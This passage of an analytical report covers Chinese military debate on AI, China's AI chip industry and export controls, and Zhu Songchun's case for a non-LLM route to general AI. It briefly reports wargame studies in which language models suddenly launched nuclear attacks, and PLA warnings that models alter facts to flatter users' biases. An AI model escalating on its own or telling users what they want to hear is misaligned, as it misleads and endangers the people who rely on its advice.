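2. The leader gains an advantage that older weapons cannot offset. Extra ships and missiles are of little use to commanders who keep reacting to a situation that has already changed.
3. A late starter can be coerced. A rival that expects to win can make demands without fighting, and the weaker country may have no time to catch up.

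Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University who designed its first large-scale computer wargaming system, wrote in 2016 that China could make up for late mechanization by buying new equipment, and for late informatization by working at it for long enough. But with intelligentization, he warned, "Once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up". His reason was that war might not allow the time, but war could also come before a country had caught up in tanks. To show that AI is different, he needed to explain why a lead in it would keep growing.

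In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a full-page article in PLA Daily, Rong Ming and Hu considered the objection that AI merely improves existing weapons, and that people might be overrating it as they once overrated cyberwarfare. They replied that human-level AI would be different, mainly because it would speed up science and technology in general, so a country that had it first could then improve everything else faster. They also suggested that in a very unequal contest the weaker side might get no chance to act.

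Other writers see an opportunity in the same change. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake rivals while warfare is changing. If AI makes traditional strengths less valuable, the United States has more to lose because it has more of them. Liu and Hu both assume that AI disrupts the existing military order. Whether that helps China depends on how fast it can move and whether a war comes first.

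The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 gave Chinese authors a case to test these ideas on. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that a PLA Daily commentary described the war as the first to use AI at every stage of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results of strikes. That supports the claim that AI changes how wars are fought.

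The evidence is mixed on whether older weapons can offset an American advantage in AI. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes an analysis by Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who emphasised Iran's use of cheap drones to exhaust far more expensive interceptors. Kuang Lasheng, a researcher at the same academy, argued that American AI could find targets quickly only because people had already spent years gathering intelligence. A weaker country can evidently impose heavy costs without matching its opponent's AI. But the opening attack still killed Iran's supreme leader, which offers little reassurance to anyone who fears a surprise strike.

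### Doubts in the same journals

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) gives an early picture of Chinese misgivings. It reviews 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics wrote from 2016 to 2020. The review is now dated because the articles predate ChatGPT and the American chip controls of 2022.

The Chinese defence writers expected AI to improve detection, targeting and strikes, but they worried about relying on it. An enemy could fool a system with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misreads them. Hackers could break into the networks commanders use to give orders. The writers also thought AI could lead to miscalculation and escalate a conflict.

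Their concern about retaliation bears on Wang Li's argument. China has nuclear weapons, so trying to coerce it would be enormously risky for the United States, however good American AI became. That protection holds only if some missiles survive a first strike, leaders have time to order retaliation, and the orders reach the missile crews. The Chinese writers CSET studied feared that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems to attack and shorten its time to respond. They pointed to an AI-guided American anti-ship missile, software that automatically finds and exploits security flaws, and decision-support software. CSET advised American leaders to weigh the drawbacks before building a system that automatically tracks China's truck-mounted missile launchers.

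If those fears are justified, an American lead in AI could weaken China's nuclear forces, its clearest protection against coercion. China wouldn't necessarily have to match American AI, because more launchers, decoys or backup communications might protect those forces sooner. A race could also make matters worse if both countries leave less time for human decisions. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, a paper from Fudan University, recommends stronger Chinese capabilities and an international code of conduct.

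Rong and Hu found another difficulty with deterrence. AI weapons deter an enemy much less if humans keep the authority to fire, but giving machines that authority lets them make life-and-death decisions, and Rong and Hu cited wargame research in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks". They also reasoned that if AI favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence, which makes war more likely.

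Bresnick's later sample shows that such doubts were common. He read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and looked closely at 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Twenty of the 59 were by PLA-affiliated authors, 16 by people in the defence industry and 12 by academics at civilian universities. Most thought the United States was ahead, and many did not trust AI systems whose decisions nobody could explain. They also feared that such systems could hit friendly troops or civilians.

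Some obstacles were mundane. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy noted that the military still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. China had also not fought a war in over four decades, so it had little combat data for training AI. Data from exercises is a poor substitute if the next war differs from the exercises. Bresnick warns that many of the Chinese writers had no access to secret programmes, and that self-censorship may have softened what they wrote.

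A few authors rejected the general enthusiasm. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, whose 2022 article is in Zeng's sample, wrote that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". They were right that a military can lose by adopting a technology too early as well as too late. Zeng found little of this caution elsewhere in the 140 articles. Bresnick found much more distrust of AI in articles from an overlapping period, probably because he selected ones that discussed obstacles. Even these writers mostly wanted China to develop the technology.

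### Has the fear eased?

Chinese models have come much closer to American ones since Zeng's sample ended in 2022. Nobody has published the same count for later years, so any account of that period has to rely on other kinds of evidence.

ChatGPT at first increased the anxiety. Zeng's follow-up article, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), describes Chinese fears of losing ground to the United States and of a threat to the regime's ideological control. The fear of losing ground persisted in January 2025, when Rong and Hu told PLA readers to study human-level AI "so as not to fall behind" and to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". They used the English abbreviation "AGI", which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. But PLA Daily printed their article one day after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the company famous, which was too early to show how military authors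 reacted to its success.

Military writing on AI has kept growing since then. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles and found that the number about AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The number of articles insisting that a human commander must have the final say rose faster, from 45 to 153. Lim matched keywords and phrases, so his figures show which subjects the military chose to publish on, not what officers privately believe.

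The tone seems more confident in 2026. Breaking Defense reports that PLA scholars took the Iran war as a sign that China was already modernising its forces in the right way. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi told the Politburo in July that the military had made "significant progress", but also called for "decisive" advances and an "intelligent military system". The PLA Daily commentary on Iran called a rapid shift to military AI "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to gain the advantage in future wars. Chinese defence writers still sound urgent, but they now talk more about gaining an advantage than about being backward.

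For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA invited companies to bid for work. Many requests were for technology to use against American strengths, including ways to detect American ships and submarines and to counteract space-based systems. One request was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

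Probasco and colleagues think many of the projects were experiments, because most budgets were small and deadlines were often only three to six months. They could not tell whether any of the resulting systems worked. Some notices asked for DeepSeek's models, which suggests that China's civilian progress in AI was already useful to its military. Others asked for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, so the PLA was still seeking its main rival's technology to help it catch up.

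Better models do not solve the PLA's human problems either. Probasco and colleagues believe the PLA wants AI advice partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) argues that PLA authors treat AI as a quick substitute for the combat experience the force lacks. This is hard to reconcile with the insistence on human command that Lim documents, because an inexperienced commander is less likely to notice when a machine is wrong. The problem got worse in January 2026, when China put two of its most experienced generals under investigation.

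AI that flatters its users would make such mistakes harder to catch. In June 2026, PLA Daily warned that models might alter facts to suit a user's biases, which it called a "severe threat" (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) describes a related Chinese worry, the "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors destroy trust in AI advice and weaken the commander who relies on it.

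The fear has probably changed more than it has eased. Chinese authors have less reason to worry that their country cannot build good models, but they still worry about whether the armed forces can use them well. A high score on a public test does not show that they can. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related publications and found that the main concern had become integration, which means connecting AI systems, sensors and different branches of the military so that they work together. They also found growing awareness that these connections would give an enemy new weaknesses to attack.

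### Threat, budgets or imitation?

Wang Li's employer makes military electronics, so it benefits from warnings that China urgently needs more military AI. In Bresnick's sample, the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance was more direct. He argued that Chinese firms would find it "impossible" to get the best foreign technology, and asked for a policy to fund companies like those he represents. CSET found that authors often used the gap with the United States to justify faster research and investment.

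Chinese writers were also citing American progress before the two countries became rivals in AI. Qian did so in 1988, when few people thought of China and the United States as competitors in the field. An American example may simply be the most effective way for a Chinese author to draw attention to a new technology.

Imitation also explains some of the writing. Zeng argues that the Chinese government quickly copied the American approach of 2016 in its own national plan, and that military authors borrow American ideas and even terms. But Dahm found that they use the borrowed material differently. In his account, American planners mostly want AI to make attacks more lethal, while the Chinese want to paralyse the enemy's information networks.

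Relying on American documents can also lead Chinese writers to exaggerate the threat. CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, at times because they cited outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared this with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. Pentagon plans are partly requests for money, so a Chinese author who takes them literally may repeat promotional claims as evidence of danger. Zeng describes a similar process in the United States, where warnings that China is winning have helped to justify restrictions and spending that then alarm the Chinese.

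The fear may still be sincere, since an engineer can believe that the danger is real and also want the contract. Bresnick points out that the writers are addressing other Chinese experts in Chinese, so they have little reason to deceive foreigners. Many also describe faults in AI that would be awkward in a simple sales pitch, though some then recommend research into fixing them. The PLA's requests for ways to find American ships and submarines show that concern about the United States extends beyond the journals. But they are weaker evidence of fear, because a military preparing to attack Taiwan and keep the US Navy away would ask for much the same equipment.

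## The chip debate: same track or different track

The Chinese armed forces and civilian labs both want chips that Washington is trying to keep out of China. Chinese engineers were discussing how to make their own well before the 2022 export controls. In a 2016 interview, Sun Ninghui, who directed the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described three ways to advance: improving imported technology, overtaking on the curve, and taking an alternative route. DigiChina's *Debating China's AI Path* (2019) matches each to a Chinese chip project.

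### Three ways to advance

A company can improve imported technology by licensing a foreign design, learning how it works and upgrading it. The server maker Sugon did this through a joint venture with the American chip designer AMD, and the Chinese chip company Hygon grew out of that venture. This approach is the cheapest and quickest because the buyer starts with a working design and the software that already runs on it. But the supplier chooses which generation to sell, and its government can forbid further sales. If the supplier moves on to a different design, the buyer has to purchase again or stay with the old one.

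DigiChina's example of overtaking on the curve is Loongson, a general-purpose processor that used MIPS, an American instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands). Building one's own chip along the leader's track takes longer and costs more than improving an import, but the engineers know what they are aiming for and keep their skills if a licence ends. They hope to overtake when the leader changes direction, though that change could just as easily make their work obsolete. Loongson is an awkward example because MIPS was never mainstream. Programs for one instruction set don't run on another without translation, so Loongson's engineers followed the leaders in design without getting their software.

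Sun's example of an alternative route was Cambricon, a start-up that in 2016 released a processor for neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI. Chinese phone makers used its designs. Sun thought Cambricon had taken the lead in AI by staying out of the markets where Qualcomm and Microsoft were strong. Costs and delays are hardest to predict on this route, because there is nothing to copy and possibly no customers yet. But no foreigner holds the licence, and a rival's change of direction does little harm unless customers follow it.

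Sun presented the three ways as complementary. DigiChina explains that very few Chinese companies could do what Cambricon had done. Sun also had little reason to rank the three ways, since Sugon, Loongson and Cambricon all grew out of his institute. Sugon signed a partnership with Cambricon in 2016, according to 中国电子报 (2018), a Chinese electronics newspaper.

### Who should choose?

Xu Chenggang, an economist who directed the Center for AI and Institutions at the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, argued in March 2019 that the government should not be the one to pick. He noted that Chinese researchers published at least as many AI papers as Americans did between 2008 and 2012, but many of the Chinese papers received no citations. Chinese authors without American coauthors also wrote far fewer of the most cited papers than Chinese and American authors working together. Xu blamed institutions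 that judge researchers by how many papers they publish.

Xu thought the deeper cause was the state-run system, in which officials allocate all the resources but can't know which project will work in a new and highly uncertain field. He wanted industry experts to steer basic research and venture capitalists to allocate money. Investors also guess wrong, but many of them guess separately and can stop paying, while a ministry's mistake may commit the whole country. Liu Yadong, editor-in-chief of the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, made a similar argument at the same event. He wanted officials to stop planning and write rules under which companies could compete fairly.

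Official plans and awards leaned instead toward improving imported technology. A 2006 national science plan included this in "indigenous innovation", and DigiChina found the same thinking in a prestigious 2018 AI prize, whose organisers asked companies for "introducing, digesting, absorbing, and re-innovation". The organisers listed original innovation first, though, so this is weak evidence that they preferred improved imports. DigiChina argues more convincingly that a researcher who believes in an alternative route may still choose the officially approved kind of project because it is politically safer.

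Cambricon's history doesn't settle the dispute, because it fits neither a state plan nor the market Xu describes. Researchers at Sun's state institute designed an early deep-learning processor in 2013, when almost nobody was buying such chips, and both the institute and the e-commerce company Alibaba invested in Cambricon. So the state paid for the most uncertain work before private money came in.

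Xu's argument is also strongest when nobody knows what to build. Once American controls cut off access to Nvidia's best chips, Chinese firms knew fairly precisely what they needed, and state planners do better when the goal is fixed.

### Sun's second version

By 2024 Sun was worried that there was too little coordination. That April he told the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, that Chinese companies had split into rival camps, with chips, system software and applications that did not work together. *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"* (2024) reproduces the text of his lecture with an English translation.

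Nearly 20,000 people developed CUDA, the software platform that programmers use to run their code on Nvidia's chips. Sun put that at 20 times the combined staff of China's AI chip companies. He estimated that both the manufacturing processes China could use for mass production and the performance of its main chips were two to three generations behind the best. Huawei, Loongson, Cambricon, Sugon and Hygon were all on the American Entity List by then, as Geopolitechs also notes in its translation of the lecture. They included companies that used imported designs as well as companies that developed their own.

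Sun now described three systems that China could build:

- A system compatible with the American one. Most Chinese internet companies had chosen this, and Sun called it fairly realistic. But he warned that the followers would find it hard to close the gap and might see it widen, because of American limits on manufacturing and on the chips' bandwidth, divided software at home, and a shortage of good Chinese-language data.
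- A closed system for fields such as the military, weather forecasting and the courts. China would control it completely, but most Chinese companies would stay outside it and it could hardly spread abroad.
- An open system that companies around the world build together, using RISC-V, a free instruction set from the University of California, Berkeley. Many firms could then make their own chips cheaply.

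The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024) took the open system to be Sun's favourite. That seems right, since it is the only one for which he named no drawback. An obvious drawback is that a company using a free instruction set still needs a factory to make its chips, even though it no longer needs a licence.

### How the three projects fared

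Cambricon's revenue more than doubled to 9.5 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, and its net profit was 3.7 billion yuan, according to 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). Direct subsidies were only about 123 million yuan, or 3% of the profit, according to 李's *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (2026). Indirect help from the state, such as pressure on customers to buy Chinese chips, doesn't appear in the accounts.

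Cambricon is betting on much faster growth. At the end of September it held 11.7 billion yuan of inventory, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026) reports that management has set a revenue target of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028. To reach it, Cambricon would need to average about 10 billion yuan a quarter from now on, nearly three times the revenue of its latest quarter, its best so far.

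Cambricon's success is weaker evidence for the alternative route than it looks, because the company has largely left that route and now sells data center chips that compete directly with Nvidia's. Its early work on an unusual technology gave it the skills to compete, but most of its customers probably want a substitute for Nvidia.

Hygon, the successor to Sugon's venture with AMD, is bigger, though the comparison is rough because Hygon also sells general-purpose processors. Over the same nine months, its revenue rose 58% to 15 billion yuan and it made a profit of 2.8 billion. Improving imported technology therefore produced a strong company, even after Washington blacklisted it. Sugon still builds complete systems. In *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, Zhang (2026) reported for the state newspaper Global Times that Sugon opened a cluster in July 2026 with room for more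 than 100,000 Chinese-designed computing cards.

Loongson had the hardest time finding customers. A speaker whose 2018 talk the industry association SEMI published estimated that a Chinese processor company could earn about 40 million yuan a year in the protected market for "self-controlled" technology. That would not pay for a single production run. 肖 and 翟 (2022), in *0-1 芯片突破*, a Peking University teaching case based on interviews with the company, present Loongson as a lone hero that kept going for 20 years. It later replaced MIPS with an instruction set of its own. Loongson is still in business and its shares trade in Shanghai, but it is not among the six leading suppliers of AI chips to Chinese data centers that Zhang lists, with figures from the market research firm IDC:

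| Supplier | Share of China's data-center AI chip market, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% (678,000 chips) |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

The most successful Chinese supplier is thus none of Sun's three. Huawei sells almost six times as many of these chips as Cambricon.

### What Huawei's Ascend chips can do

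Huawei's Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's. At a large AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese practitioners repeatedly told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that Ascend was about two generations behind the leading foreign chips, and one called it "less than H100", a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022 (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Epoch AI similarly estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has the equivalent of about 0.7 of an H100 per chip, though most chips there are an older Ascend model.

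Huawei plans to launch its next-generation chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and says it will perform about twice as well as its predecessor, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). The chip will have 288 gigabytes of memory and move 9.6 terabytes of data a second, 2.4 times as much as the Ascend 950 (ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026)). These figures are Huawei's own, and the chip is not yet on sale.

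In the meantime, Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results and spend much of their time waiting if the connections are slow. When the connections are fast enough, customers care about the total power of the system rather than that of any one chip. Huawei's connection technology, UnifiedBus, also lets the chips share memory, so a system behaves more like one very large computer. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips in 160 cabinets.

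An earlier Huawei system, the CloudMatrix 384 from 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 of its own. By outside estimates, the Huawei system has about 1.7 times the computing power and draws about four times the electricity. One Nvidia chip therefore matches roughly three of Huawei's, and the Huawei system uses more than twice as much electricity per calculation. China has plenty of electricity, so it can probably accept the higher consumption.

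Needing three times as many chips is a harder problem, because linking chips together does not increase production. At the September 2026 launch event, Huawei's Xu Zhijun admitted that the company could not even meet demand inside China, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet also reports that Huawei cut its planned Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts blamed on limited production capacity and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If each new chip really is twice as powerful, the smaller system will roughly match the Atlas 950 with half as many chips. That would be a sensible use of scarce parts, but Huawei's largest single system would not get more powerful in 2027.

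Huawei can connect these systems into larger clusters. Its rotating chairman David Wang said the biggest could support a million processors, and that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 smaller linked systems to over 370 customers (AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026)). Wang didn't say how many chips those systems contained. A million-chip cluster would use more than ten months of Huawei's total chip shipments in China at the early 2026 rate.

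Huawei's 28% share of the Chinese market is also a poor measure of how much computing power it produces, because the IDC figures in Zhang's article seem to count chips, and Nvidia's chips are usually more powerful. Nvidia also sells most of its chips outside China, which helps explain how Huawei can come close to Nvidia's share of the Chinese market while producing about 1/25 as much computing power overall. Another estimate in the article puts China's share of the world's AI chip supply at 6%, although China accounts for 20% to 30% of demand.

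### Training and serving

Claims that a Chinese model "runs on Chinese chips" usually concern serving, or answering users' requests with a finished model. Training is much harder to move to Chinese chips. Sun told the legislators that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) typically takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips for two to three months. A fault in a few chips can interrupt the whole run. A company serving a model can run many separate copies on small groups of chips and switch one group at a time.

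The known cases show the difference:

| Model | Work | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Training | Nvidia H800, a weaker version for the Chinese market |
| Moonshot's models | Training | Allegedly Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia |
| A version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Training | Huawei Ascend |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Serving by Huawei's cloud business from February 2025 | Huawei Ascend |

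Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) write in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek used the H800 for its two models. The cases of Moonshot and Z.ai come from Paul Triolo's part of the Shanghai report. The Global Times describes another model, Spark-X2.6 by the speech technology company iFlytek, as "based on fully domestic computing power", which could refer to training, serving or both.

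Z.ai's case shows that a serious developer can train a large model on Ascend. It doesn't show how much longer the training took or what it cost, and the phrase "a version" suggests that Z.ai may not have depended on that training. Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the report, found that Chinese labs still train their frontier models mostly on Blackwell-class chips, which they access through partners abroad. Adapting a model to Chinese chips also takes engineers' time. Huawei says its AI chips have 5,270 monthly active developers, a small number compared with Nvidia's.

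Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move serving, fine-tuning and overflow work to Huawei first, and the main training of their best models last. He thinks the Atlas 950 could change this once leading developers have tested it. Graylin is less optimistic about linked chips, which he considers an expensive but workable way to train models and much less effective at lowering the cost of each answer. If he is right, developers have moved serving to Chinese chips first because it is easier to move, even though the linked systems save the least money there.

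Some developers are already designing models with Chinese chips in mind. In August 2025 DeepSeek said the number format in its V3.1 model suited "next-generation" Chinese chips that were soon to be released, according to 环球时报, the Chinese-language sister paper of the Global Times. A number format determines how precisely a chip stores the values it calculates with, and chips run fastest with formats they were designed for.

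### Did export controls remove the choice?

American controls clearly helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. Nvidia's shipments to China were 44% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese AI researchers focused more on compression and other ways of saving compute after the 2022 controls. They describe this only as an association, since researchers everywhere had reasons to make models cheaper.

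The pressure to rely on Chinese suppliers varied. Graylin reports that Huawei has internally accepted its blacklisting as permanent, which leaves it little choice but to use them. Beijing's preferences put state bodies that want a fully domestic system in a similar position. Private labs that can rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia still have a choice, and they mostly choose Nvidia for training. Nvidia also remained the largest single supplier inside China.

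Supporters of the controls see the two-generation gap and the extra engineering work as proof that the policy is working. Critics answer that Chinese companies will keep their workarounds even if Washington later reverses the policy. Graylin accepts both points. He thinks the controls hurt Chinese firms at the frontier, but that further tightening will achieve less and less because those firms have organised themselves around the shortage. The critics' point depends on supply, however, because a workaround that needs three chips in place of one can last only if factories can make enough chips. Graylin's Chinese contacts thought China was about five years from having its own version of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

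The controls forced many buyers to find a domestic supplier, but not to adopt a different technology. They may even have made a different technology less attractive. A lab that suddenly loses access to Nvidia still has models and code designed for Nvidia's systems and staff used to working with them, so it wants the closest replacement it can get. *我国人工智能芯片发展探析* (2025), an article in a Chinese engineering journal, covers one alternative China might try, neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way nerve cells work. It also recommends new architectures and open-source development. None of the big Chinese suppliers built its sales on neuromorphic chips.

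Sun's 2016 definition of an alternative route requires both independent technology and staying off the rival's track. Huawei's Ascend meets only the first requirement. Huawei designs its own processors, connections and software, so a change to Nvidia's CUDA would not break an Ascend system. But Huawei sells to Nvidia's customers for the same work, and it wants Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Huawei's large systems of linked chips are a different way to build the computer, and perhaps a lasting contribution, although Nvidia links its chips too.

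Ascend is therefore best described as the same track with domestic parts. It protects Huawei's customers from dependence on an American supplier, but not from a change in AI methods. Huawei designed these systems for the enormous calculations behind large language models. If researchers found a better method that needed far less computing, much of the effort spent on linking chips would lose its value.

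## Zhu Songchun's case for a different technical route to general AI

Zhu Songchun was looking for a different route to general AI long before the US chip controls. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and worked on computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), before he returned to China in September 2020. He thinks China should stop copying the American focus on ever larger language models. Zhu uses "general AI" to mean human-level AI that has its own motives and something like human understanding.

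### The January 2025 interview

Zhu made his case at a Peking University forum about a week before DeepSeek released R1. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) is a write-up of an interview with him for Economic View, a financial news site of the state-run China News Service.

Zhu first argued that Americans have persuaded the world that no other country can overcome the barriers of data, compute and chips. In his view, companies elsewhere then lose confidence and invest cautiously, while international capital flows to American technology firms, which spend it on research and widen the gap. Belief in the American lead therefore helps to create it. Zhu concluded that the rivalry is also a struggle for "control of the narrative" (叙事权), which includes the power to define where AI is going. If everyone measures progress by model size and chip counts, the country with the most chips is ahead by definition.

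Zhu saw the same dependence on Western ideas in the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, when Chinese companies rushed out imitative products and, in his view, wasted a lot of money without a core breakthrough. His advice was "you do you, and I'll do me" (你打你的、我打我的), literally "you fight your way, I fight mine", a phrase Mao Zedong used to describe guerrilla strategy.

Narratives influence investors, and the large American lead in private investment is consistent with Zhu's account. But investors respond to results as well, and American companies had the strongest models at the time. Zhu also has a stake in this argument, since his institute depends on the state's belief that a different route exists.

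### Small data, big tasks

Zhu calls the American method "big data, small task", because a model trains on trillions of words and word fragments but only has to predict the next one. He wants "small data, big tasks", meaning a system that learns from few examples and handles an open-ended range of jobs. In the interview he said general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values instead of being driven by data.

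Zhu illustrates the difference with a parrot, which can repeat many words, and a crow, which can pursue its own goals in the real world. The crow and the slogan appear in *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, an essay from his UCLA years, so he didn't invent the argument to excuse a shortage of chips.

"Small task" is a little unfair to next-word prediction. The task is simple to describe, but a system that predicts the next line of a proof well has to follow the proof in some sense. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they give models problems with checkable answers and reward successful attempts. This can cover a great many tasks.

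*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), written for CSET, collects earlier statements by Zhu, including his best-known comparison. He likened the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon. A climber can gain height every day and never get there. The comparison holds only if progress on language models can't lead to general AI, which is the point in dispute.

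### Two claims and what follows from them

Zhu argues on scientific grounds that making existing large models bigger cannot produce general AI. He says that nobody can interpret these models, that they may leak data, and that they lack a cognitive architecture (a designed structure for thinking) and "causal and mathematical reasoning capabilities".

Zhu also makes a strategic argument, less directly, that a country on the American path will remain a follower. The United States chose the direction and has more compute, so China would always be reacting. This could be true even if large models lead to general AI. Large models could also fail without benefiting China, if American labs are the first to find what works.

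Different conclusions need different premises:

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| China should fund some research outside large models | Large models might not be enough |
| China should stop building large models | They cannot reach general AI, and their everyday uses aren't worth the cost |
| China can pass the United States by another route | Another method works sooner or more cheaply, and American labs can't quickly copy it |
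| Chip controls will matter much less | Another method works and needs far less compute |

Only the second of these conclusions depends on Zhu's full scientific claim. The first requires a much weaker claim, and the last two require a different method that works, which he hasn't yet shown. The strategic claim explains why China would want such a method, but it isn't evidence that one will be found.

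Recent history gives the strategic claim mixed support. Kimi K3 fell in the rankings within two months, as Zhu would predict for a follower. Hannas and colleagues suggest that a Chinese bet on alternatives could repeat the country's success with solar panels, where it now makes at least 75% of the world's supply. But that success fits Zhu's argument badly, because China won mostly by making an established technology more cheaply and in enormous quantities, which shows that a follower can take the lead.

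### How many Chinese scientists agree?

Hannas and colleagues drew on public statements by leading scientists, government documents and research papers. To find the papers, they searched in Chinese and English for work that mentioned both large language models and general AI, appeared in 2021 or later, and had mainly Chinese authors. A database search produced about 35 documents and a web search 43 more. The team rejected 15 as off topic, and a specialist picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of Chinese research on the faults of large models.

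The list includes work on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), weak logic, long documents and social understanding. It shows that serious researchers at China's main institutions are studying these problems. It doesn't show how common the doubts are, because the specialist chose the 24 papers for that content and nobody made a similar list of American papers. Many of the papers also come from Zhu's own circle. BIGAI appears on ten, and Zhu is a named author of at least six. Several others aim to make large models better or easier to adapt, which doesn't support abandoning them.

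The CSET study recommends more public money for alternatives to large models. One member of its team, Maximilian Riesenhuber, is a neuroscientist who co-directs a neuroengineering centre. This may help explain the team's sympathy for brain-inspired work, though it doesn't discredit the findings.

The scientists quoted in the study disagree with one another about what to do:

- Tang Jie of Z.ai thinks that scaling, which means using larger models with more data and compute, "still has a long way to go". He also thinks human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", and that the brain can provide ideas without being a blueprint.
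- Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua complains that large models waste compute, don't truly understand the physical world and have trouble with how they divide up text. He wants to combine them with physical laws and organised stores of facts.
- Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), expects scaling to keep working. He wants to join large models to brain-inspired systems and to machines that learn from their surroundings.
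- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences goes furthest. His team believes that only a system that mirrors the brain's structure and the way it evolved can become "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans".

Tang, Zhang and Huang all want to keep building large models and supplement them. In a June 2024 essay, Zhang describes large models as a foundation that engineers can extend into cars, robots, factories and power grids. Zeng's views are much closer to Zhu's, as are those of Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive who doubts that the current technical route can lead to real intelligence.

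Some prominent Chinese scientists reject Zhu's view. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, said in December 2024 that scaling had not slowed significantly, and he called large models that handle images and sound as well as text "the ultimate models for AGI" (TMTPost, *Multimodal Large Models on the Horizon, and the AGI Singularity Is Approaching* (2024)). Others take a middle position. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said that rising energy and data costs had led people to question the scaling route (郑, *专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径* (2024)), but his remedy was a model that combines general ability with specialist skill. Company scientists also discussed where AI should go next at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026 (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026)).

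Government documents follow the same pattern. Hannas and colleagues cite measures on general AI that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023. Four of the five items in the technology section concern large models, and the fifth calls for "new paths", including brain-inspired and embodied AI. China is pursuing several approaches, but large models are the main one.

### Brain-inspired and embodied AI

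Zhu's route overlaps with two others that Chinese planners support. One is brain-inspired AI, which borrows more from biology than today's models do. The artificial neurons in a language model pass numbers to one another. During training, backpropagation traces each error to the connections that contributed to it and adjusts them slightly. Real neurons are often inactive and send brief pulses whose timing carries information. The brain also has many cell types and specialised regions.

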